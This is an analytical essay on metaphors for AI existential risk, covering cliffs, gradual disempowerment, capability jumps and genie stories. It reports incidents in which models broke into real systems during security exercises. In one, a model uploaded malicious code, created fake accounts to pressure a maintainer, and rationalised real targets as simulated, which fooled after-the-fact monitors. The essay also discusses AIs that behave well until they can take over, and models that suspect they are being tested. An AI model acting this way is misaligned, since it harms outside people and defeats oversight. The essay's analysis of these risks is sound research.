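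The largest omission in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately left for later work. The paper considers only people who are alive now. When he posted it online, Bostrom added that the later work might never get done, and advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Häggström thinks Bostrom can't disown the conclusion so easily, since he chose which half of the question to publish first. Including future generations could reverse the answer, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

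He defends the narrower view by saying that philosophers take it seriously and that governments do far more for living citizens than for people who may exist in the distant future. His critics reply that governments also plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether any exist.

The surgery metaphor makes this easy to overlook because it has only one patient. Every living person will die without some radical advance in medicine, so each resembles the heart patient. Humanity as a whole doesn't, because new people are born. Humanity faces other dangers, but nobody has diagnosed it with a condition that will kill it within 40 years. The case for operating is therefore much stronger for individuals than for the species.

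Even for individuals, the danger may not come from a single operation. In another footnote, Bostrom accepts that superintelligence could arrive through many small advances and deployments, with no launch date, although he expects his reasoning to still apply. A long course of drugs would then be a better comparison than surgery. Doctors can lower the dose or stop the treatment when side effects appear, provided they notice them in time for the patient to recover.

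## The cliff: a sudden and final fall

A doctor who notices side effects in time can stop the treatment. A cliff allows no such correction, because nobody who has gone over the edge can step back. Applied to AI, the metaphor has these premises:

1. There is an edge, a definite point at which the catastrophe begins.
2. The ground before the edge is safe.
3. The fall is sudden.
4. The fall is final.
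5. Everyone falls together.
6. So people have to stop before they reach the edge.

Anyone who accepts these premises has answered two of the four questions, since the harm is discrete and nobody can undo it. The other two, who is in control and whether they can stop, depend on how people are travelling, which speakers describe in two very different ways.

### Along the edge or towards it

Toby Ord calls the present period of history "the Precipice", a time when humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so. In this version, people are walking along a ledge beside a drop, and they reach safer ground if they keep their footing.

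Other people describe a runaway train heading towards a cliff. Staying on course would kill the passengers and stopping would end the danger, so a pause in AI development would save them. On the ledge, a pause would only give people time to look for a foothold, and something else, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, could still knock them off. Walkers also choose their own steps, whereas passengers depend on a driver. A runaway train has no working brake, so anyone who demands that it stop must believe it can still be controlled.

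Some campaigners argue from the train to an immediate halt, roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can see where the edge is, or be sure that there is one.
2. AI could advance suddenly, leaving no time to react.
3. Nobody knows which abilities are dangerous, so safety tests may look for the wrong ones.
4. Stopping takes a long time.
5. Stopping gets harder every day.
6. So developers should stop now.

Step 1 is true, but it was just as true in 2015, when the most impressive AI systems played board games. On its own, it would have justified stopping then. The argument needs a reason to think the edge is closer now, and steps 2 and 3 are meant to provide one.

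For step 3, campaigners use the example of a chess player facing a much stronger opponent. The player can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. The example is a good reason to distrust a short list of dangers, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, once an AI system is much more capable than people in general, but it doesn't help anyone tell when a system has reached that level. The same campaigners accept that a program trained only to play Go is probably harmless however well it plays, so finding out what a system can't do still has some value.

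Step 4 has the most support. Stopping would take time, because the US government would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and then bring in everyone else. A car with a long stopping distance has to brake in fog before the driver can see the hazard. But this shows only that governments should start preparing to stop. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, describes what preparation would involve. It calls for an "off switch", which would require governments to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who can order a shutdown. A government could build all this before deciding whether to use it.

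Waiting is still a mistake if the switch becomes harder to build each year, as step 5 implies. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it. An operator whose power grid depends on an AI model can't simply switch the model off. But the Commerce Department's order in June and the bills before Congress suggest that political restraints on AI are getting stronger.

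The last step also has to account for people who would rather stop later, when more advanced models could teach safety researchers more. Their plan works only if they know roughly where the edge is, keep the brake working and stop before they reach the edge. The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since they need only be confident that the next stretch of ground is safe. Many of them are confident of this because nothing terrible has happened so far.

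### What a safe record proves

How much a safe record should reassure us depends on how the danger works. If each step forward carries a known 5% risk of disaster, ten safe steps give us no new information about the risk, and the eleventh is as dangerous as the first. Russian roulette works this way if the player spins the cylinder before every pull of the trigger.

Now suppose that every step carries the same risk p, but nobody knows what p is, and that at the start every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The chance of n safe steps in a row is (1 − p)^n, so small values of p become more credible as the safe steps add up. The chance of disaster at the next step is the average of p weighted by that credibility, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

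∫p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is 1/2 before the first step and 1/12 after ten safe ones, so a safe record is very good news.

The cliff metaphor suggests something else. If there is an edge at one of N steps, each equally likely, then n safe steps rule out n of the places where it could have been. The chance that it comes at the next step is

1/(N − n)

With N = 20, the risk is 1/20 at the first step and 1/10 after ten safe ones.

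| Safe steps so far | Known risk of 5% | Unknown but constant risk | Edge somewhere in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 15 | 5% | 6% | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The same ten safe steps leave the danger unchanged, cut it to a sixth or double it.

The last column assumes that there is an edge. Lowey reported that Bengio told his Montreal audience in 2024 only that there might be one. If c is the initial chance that an edge exists somewhere in the N steps, the risk at the next step after n safe steps is c/(N − cn). With c at 50% and N at 20, ten safe steps raise the risk of the next step from 2.5% to 3.3% but lower the chance that an edge exists from 50% to 33%. A person can therefore reasonably become more hopeful about the whole journey while becoming more nervous about the next step.

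None of these models fits AI very well. The optimistic one assumes that every step is equally risky, but each new generation of AI systems can do things the previous one couldn't. The pessimistic one assumes that the edge lies no farther than some point, but nobody knows where that point would be.

Another reason a record of no extinctions is weak evidence is that anyone looking back will find that humanity survived, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount such a record. Smaller accidents don't have this problem because they leave people to count them, and AI has begun to cause some, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

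### One critical try

MIRI also distrusts a safe record because it expects any superintelligence to pursue goals that its developers didn't intend, and to treat being shut down or corrected as an obstacle to those goals. Such a system would behave well until it was able to take over. Developers would therefore see good behaviour from safe and dangerous systems alike, and could learn little from it. MIRI compares this to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to test whether they would abuse great power.

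On this account, the first system that could take over is also the first real test of whether developers have made it safe. MIRI calls this the "first critical try". Engineers usually get complicated technology to work by letting it fail and fixing it, but in this case a failure would leave nobody to fix it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

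But *The Problem* also contains evidence that there are warning signs before the fall. It says that the first AI systems to cross a dangerous threshold tend to be bad at their new skill. Its example is an Anthropic experiment from January 2024, in which a model with secret instructions tried, incompetently, to work out when to lie to its evaluators. MIRI worries that observers see clumsy attempts like this and conclude that the behaviour is harmless. Observers could equally treat them as warnings, which a person walking towards a cliff in fog doesn't get. MIRI answers that recognising a dangerous system doesn't make it safe, and that a cautious developer who halts doesn't stop the others. That may be right, but it means the danger comes partly from people's failure to act on warnings.

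How long the warnings last matters a great deal. In a comment on *The Problem*, one reader argued that if people had three years to work with AI of nearly human ability before it became superintelligent, a takeover would look about a third as likely. That would lower MIRI's own figure from 90% to 30%. The risk would still be enormous, but the reader argued that three years is long enough for people's choices to affect the outcome.

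### When the ground wears away

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual account "decisive" because it has one abrupt event causing the catastrophe. She quotes Ord's claim that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller AI harms build up and interact, making society less able to withstand shocks, until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

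She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda and faked evidence have made it hard for people to agree on facts. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch everyone, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

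This story still ends with a sudden fall, but because of the small harms before it, a smaller shock can now cause it. Suppose, as a simple model, that a society can absorb any shock smaller than R, and that the chance of a larger one in a given year is e^(−R). If R is 4, the yearly risk of collapse is 1.8%. If accumulated damage halves R to 2, the risk rises to 13.5%, more than seven times as high, although the shocks are no bigger. Investigators would probably blame the cyberattack for the collapse because it happened last, but the years of damage before it would have mattered just as much.

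Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore contradicts the premise that the ground before the edge is safe. In it, biased hiring software and faked news reports harm people immediately and also make a later disaster more likely. She concludes that researchers are wrong to treat such social harms as a separate subject from existential risk. She proposes that central authorities control the most advanced AI, as they do nuclear technology, while many smaller bodies monitor particular sectors and share what they find.

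The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that society could never recover. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread around the world quickly, but the world also recovered from it, so the claim that a collapse would be permanent needs further argument. She also offers a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that isn't existential.

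### A slope with no edge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that can happen without a sudden fall. Today people influence the economy, culture and the state partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losing it in another, since whoever has economic power can use it to shape politics and culture.

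Humans could permanently lose their influence by delegating more and more to AI, even if no system rebels and no single improvement is large. At each stage, delegating more might save somebody money. The result would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, but people who watch only for a sudden fall could miss it because the loss is gradual.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance, through feedback loops that all make matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, so a trend may slow, split or reverse. Kasirzadeh compares gradual AI risk to a frog in slowly heating water. Real frogs tend to jump out if they can, and this is roughly Jedlička's objection to the comparison.

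His criticism is fair, but people can't resist without some power. Workers can strike effectively only while employers need them, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect that need to shrink. Opposition to gradual disempowerment would therefore have to come early, when the losses are still small and it is hardest to persuade people that together they matter.

Jedlička also brings back the sudden break, but places it before extremely advanced AI exists. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. He thinks the expectation of such AI could likewise disrupt society abruptly, and he calls this a "social singularity". He doesn't estimate how likely it is. If it happened, people would have to deal with a social crisis while deciding what to do about AI.

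### Moving the edge back

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also reject extinction estimates as a guide to policy, think talk of a coming superintelligence starts from the wrong comparison. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, groups AI with electricity and the internet. They still expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work. People would have time to adapt and would remain in control of AI as a tool.

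Some kinds of adoption look faster than that. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But this doesn't settle how long the larger transformation will take, because an employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a hospital may need years to change how it treats patients.

Slow adoption also does little to delay deliberate attacks, because an attacker can use a new model without waiting for any organisation to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, and propose resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and governments could help schools and hospitals find weaknesses in their computer systems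 before criminals do. In the simple model of shocks, these measures raise R and move the edge further away.

They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, and they say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A society that trusted the barrier and neglected its other defences would suffer more "when the dam eventually breaks". A bursting dam is nearly as sudden as a fall from a cliff, but here people have made the collapse sudden by relying on one defence. They grant that restricting access may help in the short run. A few months of delay could greatly help a hospital that is still fixing its software.

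Resilience has limits too. It requires many public bodies to act competently together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government isn't known for this. It also relies on people surviving the first disaster. Better defences might prevent some attacks by a hostile superintelligence, but nobody could recover from one that killed everyone. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, worries that AI models gain dangerous abilities their developers didn't foresee, which makes it harder to know what to defend.

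Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani, take rapid progress more seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of social change. They want resilience to become central to AI safety. They also observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle between a new capability and its effects. Expecting a sudden fall rather than a slope requires something like that assumption.

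### Do capabilities jump?

If AI improves steadily, people might see a dangerous ability coming. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it is a reasonable place to look for jumps. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from 169 and above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Epoch had put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain amounts to roughly four months of progress in one release. That is faster than expected, but nothing like the sudden change that the cliff metaphor assumes.

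However, an average can hide jumps in particular abilities, and the abilities that matter most are hard to test. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities AI models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Benchmark scores can also overstate how well models do real work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

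Smooth progress so far is also poor evidence against a jump caused by something new. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that its capabilities will then leap. Kapoor and his co-authors are more doubtful because, although AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The tests predate the November models, and the team plans to repeat them regularly. If agents begin to succeed, that would be a useful warning, because a self-improvement loop probably requires open-ended research.

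Even perfectly smooth progress can have sudden results when two sides compete. In the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, the chance of beating an opponent whose rating is D points lower than yours is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Suppose a program is rated 400 points below a human champion and gains 100 points every month. It wins 9% of games at first, half after four months and 91% after eight. Its rating rises steadily, but the champion goes from nearly always winning to nearly always losing. MIRI cites a real case from Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professional players to never losing one against the strongest.

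If AI systems and people ever struggle for control, people could therefore lose it suddenly even if AI capabilities improve smoothly. Smooth improvement is more reassuring about harms that don't depend on beating an opponent. For example, a medical model that gets steadily better at diagnosis won't suddenly cause a disaster by surpassing the average doctor.

### Scattered or shared harm

The harms so far look scattered. The known attacks by AI agents hit particular companies, which could repair the damage, while biased decisions affect people one at a time. The October issue of *The Epoch Brief* links to an Epoch analysis labelled "cyber incidents flat since Fable 5". The comparison covers only a few months, and a count of incidents can miss undiscovered break-ins. It also gives a small theft the same weight as a blackout. Still, the flat count is evidence against the idea that each advance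 in hacking ability immediately produces a wave of attacks.

Harms could become more concentrated even if AI doesn't become more capable. In a controlled test, Epoch had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attack six versions of the Firefox browser. The model used security patches that hadn't yet reached users to find ways to exploit the flaws they were meant to fix, at a cost of about $1,000 a version. Many people could afford that, which suggests attacks would be scattered, but a single flaw can expose Firefox's more than 200 million users at once. Whether everyone falls together depends partly on how many people rely on the same browser, power grid or AI model. Governments and companies can reduce that shared reliance without slowing AI research.

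### Thresholds and tipping points

AI companies' safety frameworks also define edges, the levels of capability at which stricter safeguards become necessary. MIRI quotes a threshold that Anthropic once associated with its fourth safety level, ASL-4: a model "unambiguously capable" of copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown indefinitely. Building such a model would be close to a point of no return, since nobody could switch it off. But the word "unambiguously" makes the threshold awkward, because a model that could probably do these things would be almost as dangerous.

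In practice, Anthropic has acted before it was sure that a model had crossed the line. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the safeguards of the level below, ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. People likewise build a guardrail some way back from the drop, so it doesn't have to mark the exact edge. But a guardrail has to stay where it is, and companies can rewrite their own frameworks, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause even if other companies didn't.

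Climate scientists have had a similar argument about "tipping points", levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that sustains itself. Researchers who use the term point out that some changes are abrupt or irreversible, and that a smooth global average would conceal them. Robert Kopp and colleagues objected in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that the label oversimplifies many different processes and leads people to confuse temperature targets, which are policy benchmarks, with properties of the climate. Governments chose 1.5°C as a target, but the climate isn't safe at 1.4°C, and at 1.6°C it would still be important to prevent 1.7°C.

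Company thresholds for AI are mostly benchmarks too. Nobody has shown that a model just below one is safe or that a model just above it is catastrophic, so a developer that passes a threshold still has good reasons to go no further. The climate debate also shows that a loss can be final without being sudden, although the cliff metaphor combines the two. An ice sheet can pass the point at which its loss becomes unstoppable and then take centuries or longer to melt. Gradual disempowerment might work the same way, becoming unstoppable long before people realize it.

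One serious limit of the comparison is that AI researchers have no earlier superintelligence to study, while climate scientists can use ice cores and past warm periods to learn how ice sheets behaved when the planet was hotter. AI researchers therefore have much less evidence for deciding where to put the guardrail.

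## The genie: literal wishes and the open bottle

The genie is the only one of the main metaphors that describes the AI itself, as something that takes instructions, rather than the situation of the people building it. Speakers use it to make two claims. One is that a powerful servant will grant a wish exactly as worded, and the wisher will regret asking. The other is that somebody has let the genie out of its bottle and nobody can put it back. Either claim can be true without the other, since a dangerously literal genie might return to its bottle after every wish, and an escaped one might never have granted a wish.

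The wish-granting version has these premises:

1. The genie obeys the wording of the wish.
2. The wording leaves out something the wisher wants.
3. The genie is powerful enough to find ways of obeying that the wisher never considered.
4. The wisher discovers the mistake too late to stop the genie or undo the damage.
5. So nobody should make a wish until they can state everything they want.

This gives an odd answer to the question of control. The wisher gives every order, and the harm comes from the order.

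### Brooms, paws and gold

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, applied such stories to computers long before computers were capable. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom fetch water and nearly drowns before his master comes back. He expected the same trouble in real life whenever people share a task with "agencies essentially foreign" to them. One of his examples was a machine that learns to play war games. If the rules for scoring a victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country to win by those rules.

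In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He feared machines that would require people to ask the right questions "in advance, without fully understanding the operations of the process". The writer Samuel Arbesman, who quotes this passage, adds that Wiener saw feedback as a remedy because it would let the machine learn what people intended. Wiener was therefore as worried about premise 4 as about bad wording. The apprentice's order was clear enough, since he did want water, but he had no way to say "stop". A broom that checked with him after each bucket would have done no harm.

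In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used "genie" for a type of AI that carries out one command and then waits for the next. A "sovereign", by contrast, acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* argues that a genie might be easier to make safe because it can question the user before and during a task and needs only enough power for that task. Bostrom also considered a genie that previews the likely result and asks for confirmation. His genie is therefore a fairly cautious design, almost the opposite of the one in the folk tale. A preview removes only premise 4, and it helps only users who can recognise a bad outcome when shown one.

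Stuart Russell prefers the story of King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and then can't eat. The lesson he draws about premise 1, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is that developers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective and instead build machines that are uncertain what people want. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions, to learn from what people do and to let them switch it off. It would treat Midas's wish as evidence that he wants to be rich, and ask whether he meant to include his food.

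### The burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the most detailed version of the story. You are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your elderly mother is inside. You have an Outcome Pump in your pocket, a mindless device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you select your mother from a photograph and set the pump to reset less often the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre, as you specified.

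If you forbid explosions, your mother might fall from a window and break her neck instead. Each added condition rules out only one disaster. Yudkowsky points out that you want her alive, but also unburned and not terrified out of her mind. You would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie is safe only if it judges outcomes as you would, and such a genie needs almost no instructions.

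The pump's arithmetic shows which premise matters most here. Suppose an outcome x would have probability P(x) without the pump, and the pump resets time with probability r(x) when x occurs. The probability of ending up with x is then proportional to

P(x) × (1 − r(x))

With a fair coin, resetting 99% of heads and 1% of tails makes tails 99 times as likely as heads. In the fire example, suppose firefighters have a one in ten chance of carrying your mother to a spot 30 metres from the centre, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her 100 metres. If the pump accepts both outcomes equally often, rescue is 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, which involves a machine that dispenses money, the pump accepts $100 ten times as often as $10. If acceptance likewise rises in proportion to distance, rescue is still 30,000 times as likely as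 the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than rescue only if the pump accepts 100 metres more than 100,000 times as often as 30 metres.

So the explosion requires both a careless wish and a device that pushes extremely hard towards the top of the scale. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, built on this idea with a design called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might ordinarily take, rather than taking the highest-scoring one. But a gentler pump isn't safe in every case. The broken neck needs much less pushing than the explosion, because people do fall from burning buildings.

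The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it resets almost every future in which the user presses it. This doesn't guarantee that the user will be satisfied, because the pump also meets its specification if the user dies before pressing the button. In Yudkowsky's example, a burning beam falls and kills the user as they reach for it. The driving metaphor assumes that a brake is either missing or works, but the pump's brake is part of what the system is optimising, and the easiest way to keep it from being used is to kill the person who would use it.

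### Understanding and caring

A firefighter who hears "Get my mother out!" doesn't need a warning about the gas main, and neither does a current language model, which will give a sensible rescue plan if asked. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, whose criticism of animal metaphors came up earlier, argued that this should change people's minds about the danger. He said earlier writers on AI risk had treated human values as extremely hard to put into a machine, yet GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. He also rejected the objection that models merely understand what people want, arguing that they act on it too, because they carry out instructions as people intended them.

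In a note added to his post in May 2024, Yudkowsky says critics have misread him. He says he meant that human values contain a lot of information, and that developers would have to get all of it into an AI's goals. He denies that he was discussing what a superintelligence could understand or predict.

Rob Bensinger argued in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, that a superintelligence might know what its makers meant better than they did. It would use that knowledge to pursue whatever goal it already had, so what they meant would affect its behaviour only if the goal included respecting it. The makers also could not wait until the system was clever enough to understand them and then ask it to adopt the right goal, because by then it might resist the change.

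Bensinger's genie ignores its makers' intentions because it follows the goal they wrote down. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text and then reward the behaviour they like, rather than writing a goal into it. The wish could therefore be either the reward used in training or the instruction a user types. A well-trained model might follow the user's intention because training rewarded doing so. This makes Bensinger's argument weaker for today's models than for the hand-programmed systems he had in mind, but training may still have instilled a different goal that usually leads to the same behaviour.

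The disagreement is easier to test if "caring" means something observable. We can say a system cares about harm to the extent that evidence of harm makes it less likely to go ahead. An experimenter can then give the system such evidence and see whether it does become less likely to go ahead.

### Models that attacked real targets

Two investigations in 2026 did roughly that. In September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The safeguards that accompany released models were also off.

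In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that were checking new packages. One of the machines leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real company's database. The model described its surroundings as a simulation throughout.

The model could have recognised that the systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real about 1% of the time. Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload. With clearer signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from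 about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the clearer signs.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos 5 in July, with internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to somebody's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

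Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. To the summary from which the model resumed its work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. Five of the other six models compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people.

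### Which premises survive

These exercises support Bensinger's half of the argument. The model had the relevant knowledge, in the sense that it could state it when asked directly, and more knowledge didn't reduce the attacks. Barnett was right that models understand what people mean. His stronger claim, that they do what people intend, failed in these exercises, though it may still describe ordinary use. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, though most of them probably offered no opportunity for this behaviour.

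But a genie that knew and didn't care would not need excuses, and Mythos 5 produced many. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid, and every such argument they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive is to finish the task.

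Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. This omission is closer to negligence than to indifference, like that of a driver who would brake for a child but isn't watching the road. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because a well-timed question could get a negligent system to apply knowledge it already has.

Wording mattered too, but less reliably than in the stories. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope, which supports premise 2. The behaviour of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, also supports it. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so better-worded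 instructions would have helped.

With Mythos 5, a direct order worked better than facts about who would get hurt. When the institute's researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples rather than all 25. In Anthropic's replays, one unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 resembles the genie in responding to commands and disregarding consequences, but the genie never forgets what the wisher said, and Mythos 5 in effect did. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. So premise 1 is too generous to the model, which was faithful to the task but did not reliably keep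 to its limits.

Premise 4 held for a while in both cases. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. That delay came from how people had set up the exercises, not from the nature of AI. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behaviour. But other new monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's excuses. Separate copies of the model did much better when they saw the evidence without the excuses. People can therefore apply Barnett's point about understanding by using one copy's judgement to restrain another's actions.

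Later models attack less often. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which would explain some of the improvement. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and models that suspect one generally don't attack. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret too, because it said in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated. Testing whether a genie cares requires keeping it from guessing that the wish is a test.

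### Out of the bottle

Wiener also used the genie in the other sense. In a 1949 essay that Vice quotes, he warned that the genie "will not willingly go back in the bottle" and that people had no reason to expect it to be well disposed to them. He wrote that every degree of independence given to a machine is a degree of possible defiance. This genie has a will of its own and defies its owners, which contradicts the premise that the genie obeys.

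Most people who say that the AI genie is out of the bottle mean something milder. The technology has spread, and the people who have it won't give it up. The premises are roughly these:

1. There is one bottle, and somebody opens it at one moment.
2. Until then, nobody outside has the technology.
3. Afterwards, nobody can take it back.
4. Everyone then has it.

People use these premises to argue for a ban before the bottle is opened and for giving up afterwards, since no rule can recover what has escaped. The same speaker can move from the first position to the second without ever thinking regulation is worthwhile.

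Wiener came close to the second conclusion. In a passage from the same period (in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*), he wrote that he and his colleagues did "not even have the choice of suppressing" the new technology and could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". Yet in January 1947 The Atlantic had printed a letter in which he refused to give his wartime research to someone working on guided missiles. He evidently thought it worth making one military user wait or look elsewhere, even though he could not stop the ideas from spreading.

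### Weights that anyone can keep

The bottle metaphor fits open weights best. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat Ergo on two coding tests. About five weeks earlier, according to The Next Web, the French company Mistral had published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4.

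A developer that regrets publishing can take down the download page, but not the copies. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model, and a recall gets each of them to delete it with a probability of 99%. The chance that every copy disappears is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. To have even a 50% chance of eliminating the model, the recall could fail with each holder no more than about once in 1,400 times. By the standard of the metaphor, the recall is hopeless.

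But the recall would leave only around ten of the 1,000 copies, as long as the holders didn't make more. How much that helps depends on the danger. If one skilled group could use the model to make a biological weapon, ten copies are nearly as bad as 1,000. If the danger is many people committing petty fraud, the recall would remove most of it.

Premise 4 is also too strong, because someone who has a model may not be able to run it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte of memory, which needs 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, so most would rent a machine or use a company that runs the model for them. A government could pressure both the rental companies and the companies that run models. That would do little against a rival state or a well-funded criminal group, but it would stop many casual users.

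Safeguards on an open model are harder to preserve than access to it. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer can't force a correction on copies it doesn't control. Both 2026 investigations concerned models running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic and the institute chose that condition for a test, but anyone with an open model can do the same for any purpose.

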